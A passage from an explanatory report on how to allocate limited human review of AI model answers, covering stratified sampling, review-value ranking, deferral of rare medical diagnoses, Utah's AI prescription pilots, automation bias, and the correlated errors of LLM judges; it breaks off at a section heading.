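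Severity on this scale is not the same as stakes. An answer that is mostly invented, such as a description of a novel that does not exist, gets the highest score even if it harms nobody. An otherwise accurate answer with one wrong digit in a drug dose could kill a patient and still score much lower.

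## Which answers should a limited number of reviewers check?

Which answers reviewers should check depends on the purpose of the review. To measure a model's average accuracy, they should check mostly answers to common queries, because these make up most of the model's answers. To measure the harm its errors do, they should check many more answers to rare high-stakes queries. To stop harmful errors before users see them, reviewers should start with answers to high-stakes queries and check little else.

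### Accuracy, harm and prevention

The hypothetical service answers a million queries a month, of which 1% are both obscure and high-stakes. Suppose that the model errs on 2% of the routine queries and 30% of the rare ones, and that an error on a rare query does 100 times as much harm as an error on a routine one.

| Queries | Number | Error rate | Errors | Harm per error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
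| Routine | 990,000 | 2% | 19,800 | 1 | 19,800 |
| Rare and high-stakes | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 100 | 300,000 |

The rare queries produce 13% of the errors but about 94% of the expected harm, mostly because their stakes are higher. If they were high-stakes but well documented, with an error rate of 2%, they would still account for half of the expected harm. If they were obscure but their errors were no more harmful than those on other queries, they would account for 13% of it.

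Prevention is the simplest of the three aims to plan for. If reviewers see answers before users do, and recognise and correct every error, checking a rare query prevents an average of 0.3 × 100 = 30 units of harm, and checking a routine query prevents 0.02. A thousand reviews would therefore prevent about 30,000 units of harm if spent on rare queries, but about 320 if spent on random ones. Reviewers should cover all 10,000 rare queries before they check any routine ones.

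Estimating error rates is different, because reviewers learn less from each further check within the same group of queries. They need to check some answers from every group and decide how many to check in each.

### Neyman allocation

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed number of reviews among groups of queries, called strata, so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible. Each stratum gets reviews in proportion to

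share of all queries × standard deviation within the stratum

The standard deviation measures how much the results vary from one query to the next. For answers that are either right or wrong, it is √(e(1 − e)), where e is the error rate, and it is largest when half the answers are wrong. A few checks are therefore enough for a stratum where nearly every answer is right.

To estimate the overall error rate of the hypothetical service, the calculation is:

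- Routine: 0.99 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.1386
- Rare: 0.01 × √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.0046

The rare stratum's share of the total is 0.0046 ÷ 0.1432, or 3.2%, so it gets 32 of 1,000 reviews. Estimating harm requires multiplying each standard deviation by the harm per error. This raises the rare stratum's figure from 0.0046 to 0.458 and its share to 77%, so it gets 768 reviews.

The next table compares these two splits with two simpler ones. The typical error is the standard error of each estimate. The true error rate is 2.28%, and the true expected harm is 319,800.

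| Split of 1,000 reviews | Routine | Rare | Typical error in the error rate | Typical error in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 990 | 10 | 0.46 points | 145,000 |
| Neyman, for the error rate | 968 | 32 | 0.45 points | 81,000 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.62 points | 21,000 |
| Neyman, for harm | 232 | 768 | 0.91 points | 19,000 |

Neyman allocation estimates the error rate only slightly better than sampling in proportion to traffic. Sampling in proportion to traffic gives a poor estimate of harm, which would typically be off by 45% because it depends on only ten rare queries. The split designed for estimating harm reduces that error to 6%, but it doubles the typical error in the estimate of the error rate.

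Reviewers who oversample rare queries have to correct for it afterwards. In the last split, about 235 of the 1,000 checked answers would be wrong, a raw error rate of 23.5%. To get the error rate across all traffic, they must average the error rates of the strata, weighting each by its share of traffic.

The allocation depends on the harm weights, which are judgements. If a rare error did only 10 times as much harm as a routine one, the rare stratum would get 248 reviews instead of 768. An equal split is a reasonable choice for a developer who is unsure of the weights, since it does almost as well as the best split in this example.

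### When the sorting is imperfect

These calculations assume that someone can tell which queries are rare and high-stakes. A detector that found 80% of them, with no false alarms, would flag 8,000 queries and miss 2,000. The expected harm from the missed queries would be 2,000 × 0.3 × 100 = 60,000, compared with 19,800 from all the routine errors. Three-quarters of the expected harm among the unflagged queries would therefore come from 0.2% of them.

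This changes the best sample for estimating harm. Neyman allocation now gives only 131 reviews to the flagged queries and 869 to the unflagged ones, because the unflagged stratum is 124 times larger and harm varies a lot within it. Most unflagged queries do no harm, and a few do a great deal. Even with this split, the estimate would typically be off by about 89,000. If the developer kept 768 reviews on the flagged queries, as if the detector were perfect, the estimate would typically be off by about 161,000.

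Checking flagged queries is still the better way to prevent harm. Each check prevents 30 units of harm on average, compared with 0.08 for an unflagged query. If the detector also wrongly flagged 1% of routine queries, fewer than half of the flagged queries would be high-stakes, but checking a flagged query would still prevent more than 160 times as much harm on average as checking an unflagged one.

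A developer who wants to prevent harm should therefore spend most reviews on flagged queries and the remainder on a random sample of unflagged queries. Reviewing the sample prevents very little harm directly, but it gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy on ordinary traffic, shows how many high-stakes queries the detector misses, and can turn up kinds of high-stakes query that nobody thought to look for.

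The slice turns up missed high-stakes queries slowly. If reviewers check 200 random unflagged queries a month, they have a 33% chance of finding at least one in the first month. Over a year they would expect to find about five, with a 99% chance of finding at least one. They can speed this up by reading more queries than they check, because recognising that a query concerns a drug dose takes seconds, while checking whether the dose is right may take much longer.

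### Grouping answers by confidence

The formula for Neyman allocation uses the error rates that reviewers are trying to discover. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reviewers can estimate a model's accuracy without knowing those rates in advance. Models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers sorted the answers into five confidence bands, merging any band with fewer than 25 answers into its neighbour. They then simulated reviewers who checked only some of the answers, ran each simulation 5,000 times, and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy.

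GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 answers checked, the typical error was:

| How the 200 reviews were divided | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equally among the confidence groups | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to each group's size | 2.46 points |
| Neyman allocation, using the true error rates | 2.41 points |

A simple random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points. Grouping by confidence therefore gave a modest gain, and dividing the reviews equally was much worse than not grouping.

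Proportional sampling did well because the groups were very uneven in size. If 90% of answers fall into one of five groups, an equal split assigns only 40 of 200 reviews to the group that determines nearly all of the average. The other 160 reviews measure the small groups precisely, but those groups hardly affect the average. Neyman allocation could improve on proportional sampling only slightly, since differences in size mattered much more than differences in variability.

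Proportional sampling also gives the strongest guarantee for reviewers who know nothing about the error rates. With 738 reviews, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within five points of the true value, whatever the accuracy of each group. This bound is conservative, and the simulated estimates fell outside that range less than 5% of the time.

The method gives an unbiased estimate even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence only determines which group an answer belongs to. Reviewers choose answers at random within each group and weight the results by group size. Choi and colleagues also tested eight models on questions with images, and all eight were overconfident. For one of them, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 59.6 percentage points. Checking only the least confident answers would miss the confident errors.

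**A two-stage version** lets reviewers approximate Neyman allocation. They first check ten answers from each group, use the results to estimate how much correctness varies within each group, and divide the remaining reviews accordingly. If all ten answers in a group are right, its estimated variation would be zero and it would get few or no further reviews. To prevent this, the researchers add half a right answer and half a wrong one to each group's results, so that ten out of ten counts as 95% rather than 100%. This correction matters for rare queries, where a short run of right answers is weak evidence that the model is reliable.

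Proportional sampling did better than an equal split in the study, which counted every error equally and so gave the largest groups the most influence on the result. In the hypothetical service, the smallest stratum accounts for most of the expected harm, so an equal split does better. Its estimate of harm would typically be off by 21,000, compared with 145,000 for a proportional split.

The same mathematics gives a better rule for harm when the error rates are unknown. Each stratum should get reviews in proportion to its share of queries multiplied by the harm per error. This product is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the rare queries and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the routine ones, so the rare queries get 503 of 1,000 reviews.

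To measure harm, reviewers would also need to group answers by stakes, because groups based on confidence alone would mix harmless and dangerous errors.

The study used multiple-choice questions with known answers and assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Reviewers of open-ended answers about obscure subjects will make some mistakes. The study shows that such mistakes bias the estimate and that checking more answers does not remove the bias.

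People can use the same approach to choose where to check an automated judge. In an example from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), the best plan had people check more answers where the judge was worse at predicting human ratings. It needed 94 human reviews, while a badly chosen plan needed 195 for the same precision. But such plans saved at most about 13% compared with checking the same share of answers everywhere.

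### Ranking answers by what a review can fix

A reviewer may find an error and be unable to correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that when the aim is to catch errors, the chance that an answer is wrong is not enough to decide which to check first. They rank answers by

review value = chance of error × ease of correction × severity ÷ cost of the review

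A reviewer can quickly replace a wrong figure if the right one is in the source table. An answer that applies a finding too broadly may look more suspicious but be much harder to correct, because the source may not show exactly how far the finding extends.

The researchers tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, after deliberately putting errors into half of them. A simulated reviewer could check 144 of the answers (20%). The researchers ranked the answers in two ways, one using only the estimated chance of error and the other using an estimate of review value.

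| Result | Ranked by chance of error | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers left uncorrected | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Wrong answers left unreviewed, weighted by severity | 54.9% | 66.8% |

With 144 reviews, at least 60% of the 360 wrong answers had to go unreviewed. Both rankings came close to that minimum, since nearly all the answers they selected were wrong. But they selected different wrong answers, so the first ranking led to about 43 corrections and the second to about 102.

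The last row shows the cost. The review-value ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because the severe errors in this test were usually hard to correct. The researchers set the scores for ease and severity by hand:

| Type of error | Ease of correction | Severity | Ease × severity | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
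| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 63% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

An answer that certainly overstates its scope scores 0.18, so it ranks below a number with a 20% chance of being wrong, which scores 0.20. As a result, reviewers checked none of the 60 answers that overstated their scope, although the researchers had rated that error twice as severe as a wrong number.

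A wider range of severity would have changed the result, because the most severe error in the test counted only three times as much as the least severe. With a severity of 100, as in the hypothetical service, an error with an ease score of 0.09 would score 9 if the error were certain, well above the score of any wrong number. The formula can therefore put rare high-stakes queries first only if the developer gives them a large enough weight.

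The effect on severe errors also varied between tests. In a smaller trial, a language model estimated the chance that each of 200 answers was wrong. Ranking the answers by that estimate alone left 69% of the severity-weighted errors unreviewed. Adding ease of correction to the ranking raised this to 77%, but adding severity as well lowered it to 64%.

A more basic problem is that the test counted a review as successful only when a fixed rule could correct the answer from the available evidence, and no people took part. In a hospital, a reviewer who cannot correct a dubious dose can still withhold it or consult a specialist, and either may prevent most of the harm. For high-stakes queries, "ease of correction" should therefore include any step that keeps a wrong answer from causing harm. Otherwise the formula would penalise obscure subjects twice, because their errors are harder to correct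 and their answers take longer to check.

The gain in corrections also depends on the scores set by hand. When Park and colleagues raised the scores used for ease of correction by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The review-value ranking left 88.8% of wrong answers uncorrected, while the simpler ranking left 88.1%. When they changed the scores at random by up to 0.3, the review-value ranking still did better in 84% of trials.

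### Searching near known failures

Developers face a similar choice before release about which test prompts to repeat. A prompt that produces a harmful reply 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing five attempts, but only a 22% chance of passing 150. Giving every prompt 150 attempts is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried to predict which prompts are worth repeating that many times.

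Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered each of 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times. An automated judge decided which replies were unsafe.

| Result | Qwen, 5 replies | Qwen, 150 replies | Gemma, 5 replies | Gemma, 150 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe reply | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

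Five replies per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but they revealed only half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail and fewer than a third of those on which Gemma could. A sample large enough to measure the rate can therefore still miss many of the failures, even when the prompts are the same.

To search more efficiently, the researchers trained a classifier on the results of the first five replies. It used the wording and meaning of each prompt to predict how likely the model was to fail. They then used these predictions to rank the prompts that had passed all five attempts. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the failures that later appeared for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma. A random tenth would contain 10%.

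Prompts similar in meaning to known failures are more likely to fail too, which accounts for much of this gain. Ranking Qwen's prompts by similarity to ones that had already failed found 2.4 times as many failures as choosing at random, compared with 2.54 times for the full classifier. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without training anything complicated.

The method still left about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures, and more than four-fifths of Gemma's, outside the top tenth, so a low score is not evidence that a prompt is safe. The number of hidden failures is also uncertain, because a prompt counted as one if the judge marked even a single reply out of 150 as unsafe. One of the researchers graded 200 replies and agreed with the judge on 80% of them, but found about a fifth of the replies that the judge had marked as failures acceptable.

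The study covered unsafe replies, and its value for factual errors is untested. Repetition adds little when a model has never learned a fact, but searching near known failures could still help. For example, if a model gives a wrong dose for one disease, reviewers could check its answers about related diseases. Such a search would not help with a subject unlike anything in the test, so the random slice would still be necessary.

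### Review that loosens as cases accumulate

Some organisations check every answer at first and then reduce the checking as the system builds up a record. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that works this way, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) for the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. An AI system from the company Nolla Health can write first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

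| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

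A fixed number of cases is good for finding common problems and poor for finding rare ones. The chance that a type of case appears at least once is 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is its frequency and n is the number of patients:

| Frequency of the case | Chance of appearing in the first 100 | Chance of appearing in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

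Review is therefore likely to loosen before physicians have seen a one-in-1,000 case. They would need to see about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of encountering one. In the third stage, each such case would have only a one-in-ten chance of being included in the 10% sample.

The safety targets do not reliably detect errors on rare cases. An AI that always mishandled a type of case that comes up once in 1,000 and got everything else right would still agree with physicians 99.9% of the time. Finding no serious adverse events in 500 patients is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.6%, or about one patient in 170.

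The pilot's other protections against rare, serious errors probably matter more than the number of cases. It covers only mild to moderate acne and topical treatments, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, as Sunil reported in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). This narrow scope lowers the stakes. The third stage also combines a random sample with targeted review of escalations and side effects, which is the right general design.

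It has the same weakness as the imperfect detector. A case gets targeted review only if the system escalates it or the patient has a side effect. If the AI mistakes an unusual skin disease for ordinary acne, nothing prompts it to escalate the case, and an acne cream may cause no side effect even though it fails to treat the disease. Reviewers would then probably catch the error only if the case fell in the random sample, which covers a tenth of cases.

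**Counting cases separately for each group** is a better rule when a system handles many kinds of query. An earlier Utah pilot allows an AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must verify the first 250 renewals of each class of drug, and about 10% after that. If one class makes up 1% of renewals, a single overall count of 250 would include only two or three of them. With a separate count, physicians check 250 renewals from that class, which takes about 25,000 renewals in total. (Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the rule differently, as review of the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.)

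Separate counts ensure that doctors check renewals of rare drugs, but they can still miss rare patients who take common drugs. A dangerous drug combination that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 22% chance of appearing in the first 250 renewals. In March 2026, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board called for a halt to the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

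The state also looks at how serious disagreements are, not only how often they occur. In its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that Doctronic had graded the cases in which its system and the clinicians disagreed. After about three months, the grades ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A regulator could use grades like these to weight errors by harm, which a target of 95% agreement does not allow.

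Weighting by harm also means that a system needs a longer record of correct answers before reviewers can check fewer of them. In the hypothetical service, a routine query carries an expected harm of 0.02. For a rare query to carry no more than that, its error rate could be at most 0.02%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 correct answers in a row. The service receives 10,000 rare queries a month, so reviewers would have to check every one for about six weeks without finding an error before they could justify treating rare queries like routine ones.

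## When does deferring rare cases to a reviewer work?

Deferring a case helps only if the reviewer handles it better than the system would have. A reviewer can easily do so on a well-documented high-stakes query, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol, by looking up the answer. On an obscure query, the reviewer may be no more likely than the model to get the answer right. A system that defers also has to accept some of the model's answers without review, and a model that is seldom right about rare diseases produces few that should be accepted.

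### Diagnosing rare diseases

*One Score, Two Decisions* tested language models on 2,000 patient records from a public collection of 10,374. Each record lists a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and the confirmed diagnosis. The models received only the findings and listed up to five possible diseases in order of likelihood, with a stated confidence in each. The study calls a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than ten people per million, and less rare if it affects at least ten.

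The researchers also tested two specialised tools that compare a patient's findings with a database. Exomiser, which clinicians already use, ranks genes, while the researchers' own tool ranks 8,553 diseases. The table gives the share of patients for whom the right disease (or gene, for Exomiser) came first.

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
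| Five medical models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 48% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 50% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, without genetic data | 21% | 13.3% |
| Researchers' own tool | 31% | 25.6% |

Seven of the eight small models scored 33–41% on the less rare diseases, and none reached 5% on the ultra-rare ones. Medical training helped little. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better, but reasoning helped it less than it appears to, because with reasoning on, the model gave no usable answer for 90 of the 939 ultra-rare patients, mostly harder cases. Among patients for whom it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the score by only 1.9 percentage points.

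A few well-known diseases account for much of the accuracy gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases. In the full collection, neurofibromatosis type 1 alone makes up 35% of the less rare cases. Giving every disease equal weight lowered the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases from about 40% to about 10%, while their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases stayed between 1.3% and 4.9%. The gap shrank from a factor of 9–25 to 2–6.

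The specialised tools lost much less accuracy on ultra-rare diseases, so the findings often contain enough information to identify the disease. The accuracy of the researchers' own tool is uncertain because some of its disease profiles draw on the same publications as the patient records. The 25.6% already excludes findings whose only source was the patient's own publication, and a stricter exclusion lowers it to 5.2%. The tool got 23% of 243 ultra-rare cases right across three outside collections, but its accuracy ranged from 0% to 54% between them. It probably beats the small models, but the study does not establish that it beats DeepSeek.

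### A ceiling that no confidence score can raise

Suppose a model diagnoses N patients and is right about a share p of them. It endorses its answers for a share c and defers the rest. The endorsed group contains cN answers, and at most pN of them can be right, because the model has no other right answers to choose from. Therefore

selective accuracy ≤ pN ÷ cN = p/c

and it can never exceed 100%. Llama 3.1 8B was right about 4.6% of ultra-rare patients, or 46 in 1,000. If it endorses 100 answers, at most 46 of them can be right, even if its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A hospital that wanted 50% accuracy at 10% coverage would need a model with p of at least 5%, which rules out all eight small models.

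The last column below, calculated from the paper's results, shows how models performed when they endorsed the 10% of answers for which they stated the highest confidence.

| Model | Right on ultra-rare diseases | Ceiling at 10% coverage | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 46% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.2% | 42% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.8% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 22.4% | 100% | 79% |

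These results overstate how well the models did, because the researchers broke ties in the models' favour. Many answers had the same stated confidence, so there was often no clear top tenth. With random tie-breaking, only one of the three DeepSeek set-ups still reached 50%.

A developer can raise the ceiling by using a more accurate model, but not by improving calibration. The developer can also have the model endorse fewer answers or loosen the definition of success. For half of its endorsed answers to be correct, Llama could endorse at most 9.2% of its answers. If the right disease only has to appear among the top five, the ceiling rules out four of the small models instead of eight.

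A system can miss the target even when its ceiling is above the target. Under the strictest exclusion of shared sources, the researchers' tool had a ceiling of 52% at 10% coverage but achieved only 12%.

### The top score and the gap to the runner-up

A system that ranks diseases usually accepts its top diagnosis when the score is high. This can go wrong because part of the score may not be specific to that disease. One patient may have many common findings that match hundreds of diseases, so that the top two score 90 and 88. Another may have fewer but more distinctive findings, with scores of 60 and 40. Going by the top score, the system would be more likely to accept the first patient's diagnosis, even though it leads by only 2 points and the second patient's leads by 20.

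The researchers write each score as a sum:

score of a disease = level shared by all diseases for that patient + part specific to the disease

The gap between the top two diseases' scores reflects only the difference between them, because subtraction cancels the level they share. For Exomiser, accuracy was 29.0% in the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the largest gaps, compared with 13.3% overall. Choosing cases by top score was useless because 228 were tied at the cut-off. Accuracy in the top tenth was between 0% and 4.3%, depending on which of the tied cases were included.

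With the researchers' own tool, accuracy was 45.8% in the top tenth by score and 81.0% in the top tenth by gap. Subtracting an estimate of the shared level from the top score raised the first figure to 80.3%. This supports the explanation, although the researchers chose one setting of that estimate after seeing the results.

**The gap is worse at detecting that the right answer is missing.** Scores of 60 and 40 have the same gap as scores of 30 and 10, but the lower pair may mean that nothing in the database fits the patient. The gap discards exactly that information. The researchers could not test this on the patient records, where the right disease was nearly always in the database, so they used a search for scientific abstracts relevant to 300 claims. They removed 10%, 25% or 50% of the abstracts, which left some claims with no relevant one, and measured AUROC for two questions:

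| Question | Top score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first result right? | 0.75–0.79 | 0.83–0.84 |
| Does the list contain any right result? | 0.70–0.72 | 0.65–0.70 |

This makes the gap less useful for obscure subjects, which are the most likely to be missing from a database. A system that defers obscure cases needs one signal for whether its first answer is right and another for whether the right answer is available.

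The gap also needs two different candidates to compare. When the researchers drew ten answers from a language model and ranked them by probability, the top two were identical in 88% of cases, and the gap had an AUROC of only 0.41. The gap's performance also depends on the unit. LIRICAL, a diagnostic tool, reports the same ranking as both likelihood ratios and probabilities. The gap's AUROC was 0.06 higher than the top score's when both were measured in likelihood ratios, but 0.28 lower when they were measured in probabilities, because most of the leading probabilities were so close to 100% that there was almost no difference between diseases.

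A developer cannot tell from the scores alone which signal is better. The paper proves this with two imaginary systems whose scores are identical. In both, the top score and the gap vary independently, and half of the first answers are right. In one system, the right answers are the half with the largest gaps, so endorsing that half gives 100% accuracy, while endorsing the half with the highest top scores gives 50%. In the other, the right answers are the half with the highest top scores, so the results are reversed. A hospital can find out which kind of system it has only by testing it on cases with known diagnoses, which are scarce for ultra-rare diseases.

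### Patients whose diagnoses are never endorsed

Of the 2,000 patients, 217 had only one or two recorded findings, and the gap rule endorsed none of the tool's diagnoses for them. It endorsed 24.6% of the diagnoses for patients with more than fifteen findings. Accuracy differed far less, as the tool correctly diagnosed 19.4% of patients with one or two findings and 24.0% of those with eight to eleven. The rule excludes patients with one or two findings because the gap tends to grow with the number of findings.

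Patients often have few recorded findings if they are at their first appointment, see a generalist, or attend a clinic that does not code symptoms in detail. The rule would always defer them, even when the tool had the right answer. Correcting for the number of findings would make the rule fairer, but accuracy among the endorsed tenth would fall from 81.0% to 70.7%.

Incomplete records also make the endorsements less reliable. In a simulation on ultra-rare cases, removing the most informative 30% of each patient's findings lowered accuracy on the endorsed tenth of cases from 83% to 62%, and removing half lowered it to 40%.

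Endorsement can do harm when it is wrong. Across all 2,000 patients, a rule that endorsed 200 diagnoses got 142 right and 58 wrong. Fifteen of the 58 would still have led to a suitable genetic test, but in seven of those the named disease had a different inheritance pattern from the real one. The family would then get the wrong advice about which relatives to test and about the risk to future children. (The paper's ethics statement claims that most of the errors point to the right tests and cites 73%, but that appears to be the share of all 200 diagnoses, right or wrong, that involve the right gene.)

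To guarantee 80% accuracy statistically at 10% coverage, a hospital would need data from about 26,600 ultra-rare patients, because the tool's accuracy is so close to that target. A 70% guarantee would need about 500 patients. Either guarantee could fail on new diseases. When the researchers tested thresholds on diseases absent from the data used to set them, the error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit in 11–44% of trials, when it should do so in at most 10%.

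The study did not measure how well physicians diagnose the deferred patients, so it cannot show that deferral improves their care.

### How clinicians respond when a prediction is withheld

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people treat a deferred case as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states, using 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. These diseases are high-stakes but not obscure.

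Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of two groups. One group saw the AI's prediction for every disease. For the other group, the system hid the predictions that were probably wrong and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm they understood the message to mean that the AI might or might not have predicted the disease and that they should judge for themselves.

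The results below cover only the diseases for which the AI's prediction was usually wrong:

| Result | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was unnecessary | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was necessary | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the AI deferred. Overall accuracy was 62% without AI and 55% when it deferred, a difference that could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in these patients.

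Clinicians may have read the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases. The order of the cases may also have had an effect, since the cases without AI always came first.

Experience with such tools may reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had used them before, accuracy was 61% both without AI and when the AI deferred. Among those who had not, accuracy fell from 64% without AI to 55% when it deferred. The study was too small to test this difference reliably, and the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians.

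The test favored deferral in one respect. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the system withheld every prediction it should have. A real system would miss some wrong predictions, especially confident ones. Clinicians in a hospital might also take more care than they did in a 20-minute online survey.

The rare-disease system would differ slightly, because a deferred patient would still get the full list of possible diseases, but without an endorsement. Physicians might treat the missing endorsement as evidence against the first disease on the list, even though it would mean almost nothing for patients with one or two findings.

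### Another model as the reviewer

Passing obscure cases to a second system is cheaper than passing them to a specialist. In the rare-disease study, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the researchers' own tool were often right about different patients. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right about 39.2% of ultra-rare cases. A classifier trained to choose between them was right about only 25.7%, compared with 25.4% for the tool alone.

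A second model can also act as a judge that marks answers right or wrong. Choi and colleagues calculated when this reduces the number of answers that people have to check in order to estimate a model's accuracy. If a judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the model's accuracy is θ, then

share accepted = sθ + f(1 − θ)

θ = (share accepted − f) ÷ (s − f)

On questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If GPT-5.5 accepts 62% of another model's answers, that model's estimated accuracy is (0.62 − 0.40) ÷ (0.84 − 0.40), or 50%. Dividing by 0.44 more than doubles any error in the accepted share. People must also check a set of answers to measure the two acceptance rates, which can take more work than checking the model directly.

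Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another, which gives 56 pairings. Only 6 of the 56 reduced the number of human checks needed on text questions, and none did on questions with images. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, reduced it by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as having no judge. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been correct nearly as often as Claude Sonnet 5.

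The count of six is generous because it ignores the cost of running the judge and the effort of finding enough wrong answers to measure f. With the judge's cost included, the best pairing saves money if a human check costs more than 9 cents, and the worst of the six only if a check costs more than $21.55. Judges may also do worse on obscure facts, which the questions were not selected to cover. However, a judge that doesn't help estimate accuracy could still help people choose which answers to check first.

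**Models often make the same mistakes.** *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may be because one wrong option is more plausible than the rest. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A developer therefore cannot rely on a competitor's strong model to be an independent check.

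A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will accept the wrong answer, and it will reject the right answer from a model that avoids the mistake. For this reason, Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underestimated that of stronger ones. Shared mistakes are especially likely on obscure facts, given the shared gaps that Aijaz and colleagues found.

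Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and specialised decision models were also correlated, so passing cases from one type to the other gained little.

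A judge given evidence doesn't need to remember the fact, but can still misread the evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten judges read the same evidence about each claim. Their accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, and from 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests whether models recognise particular people and projects, uses a stricter rule. Its judge may use any background knowledge to reject a claim about a little-known person, but may accept one only if it appears in the reference answer or concerns a major, widely documented achievement. This prevents the judge from accepting plausible inventions, but also makes it reject some true statements that the reference answer leaves out.

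### What human reviewers can check

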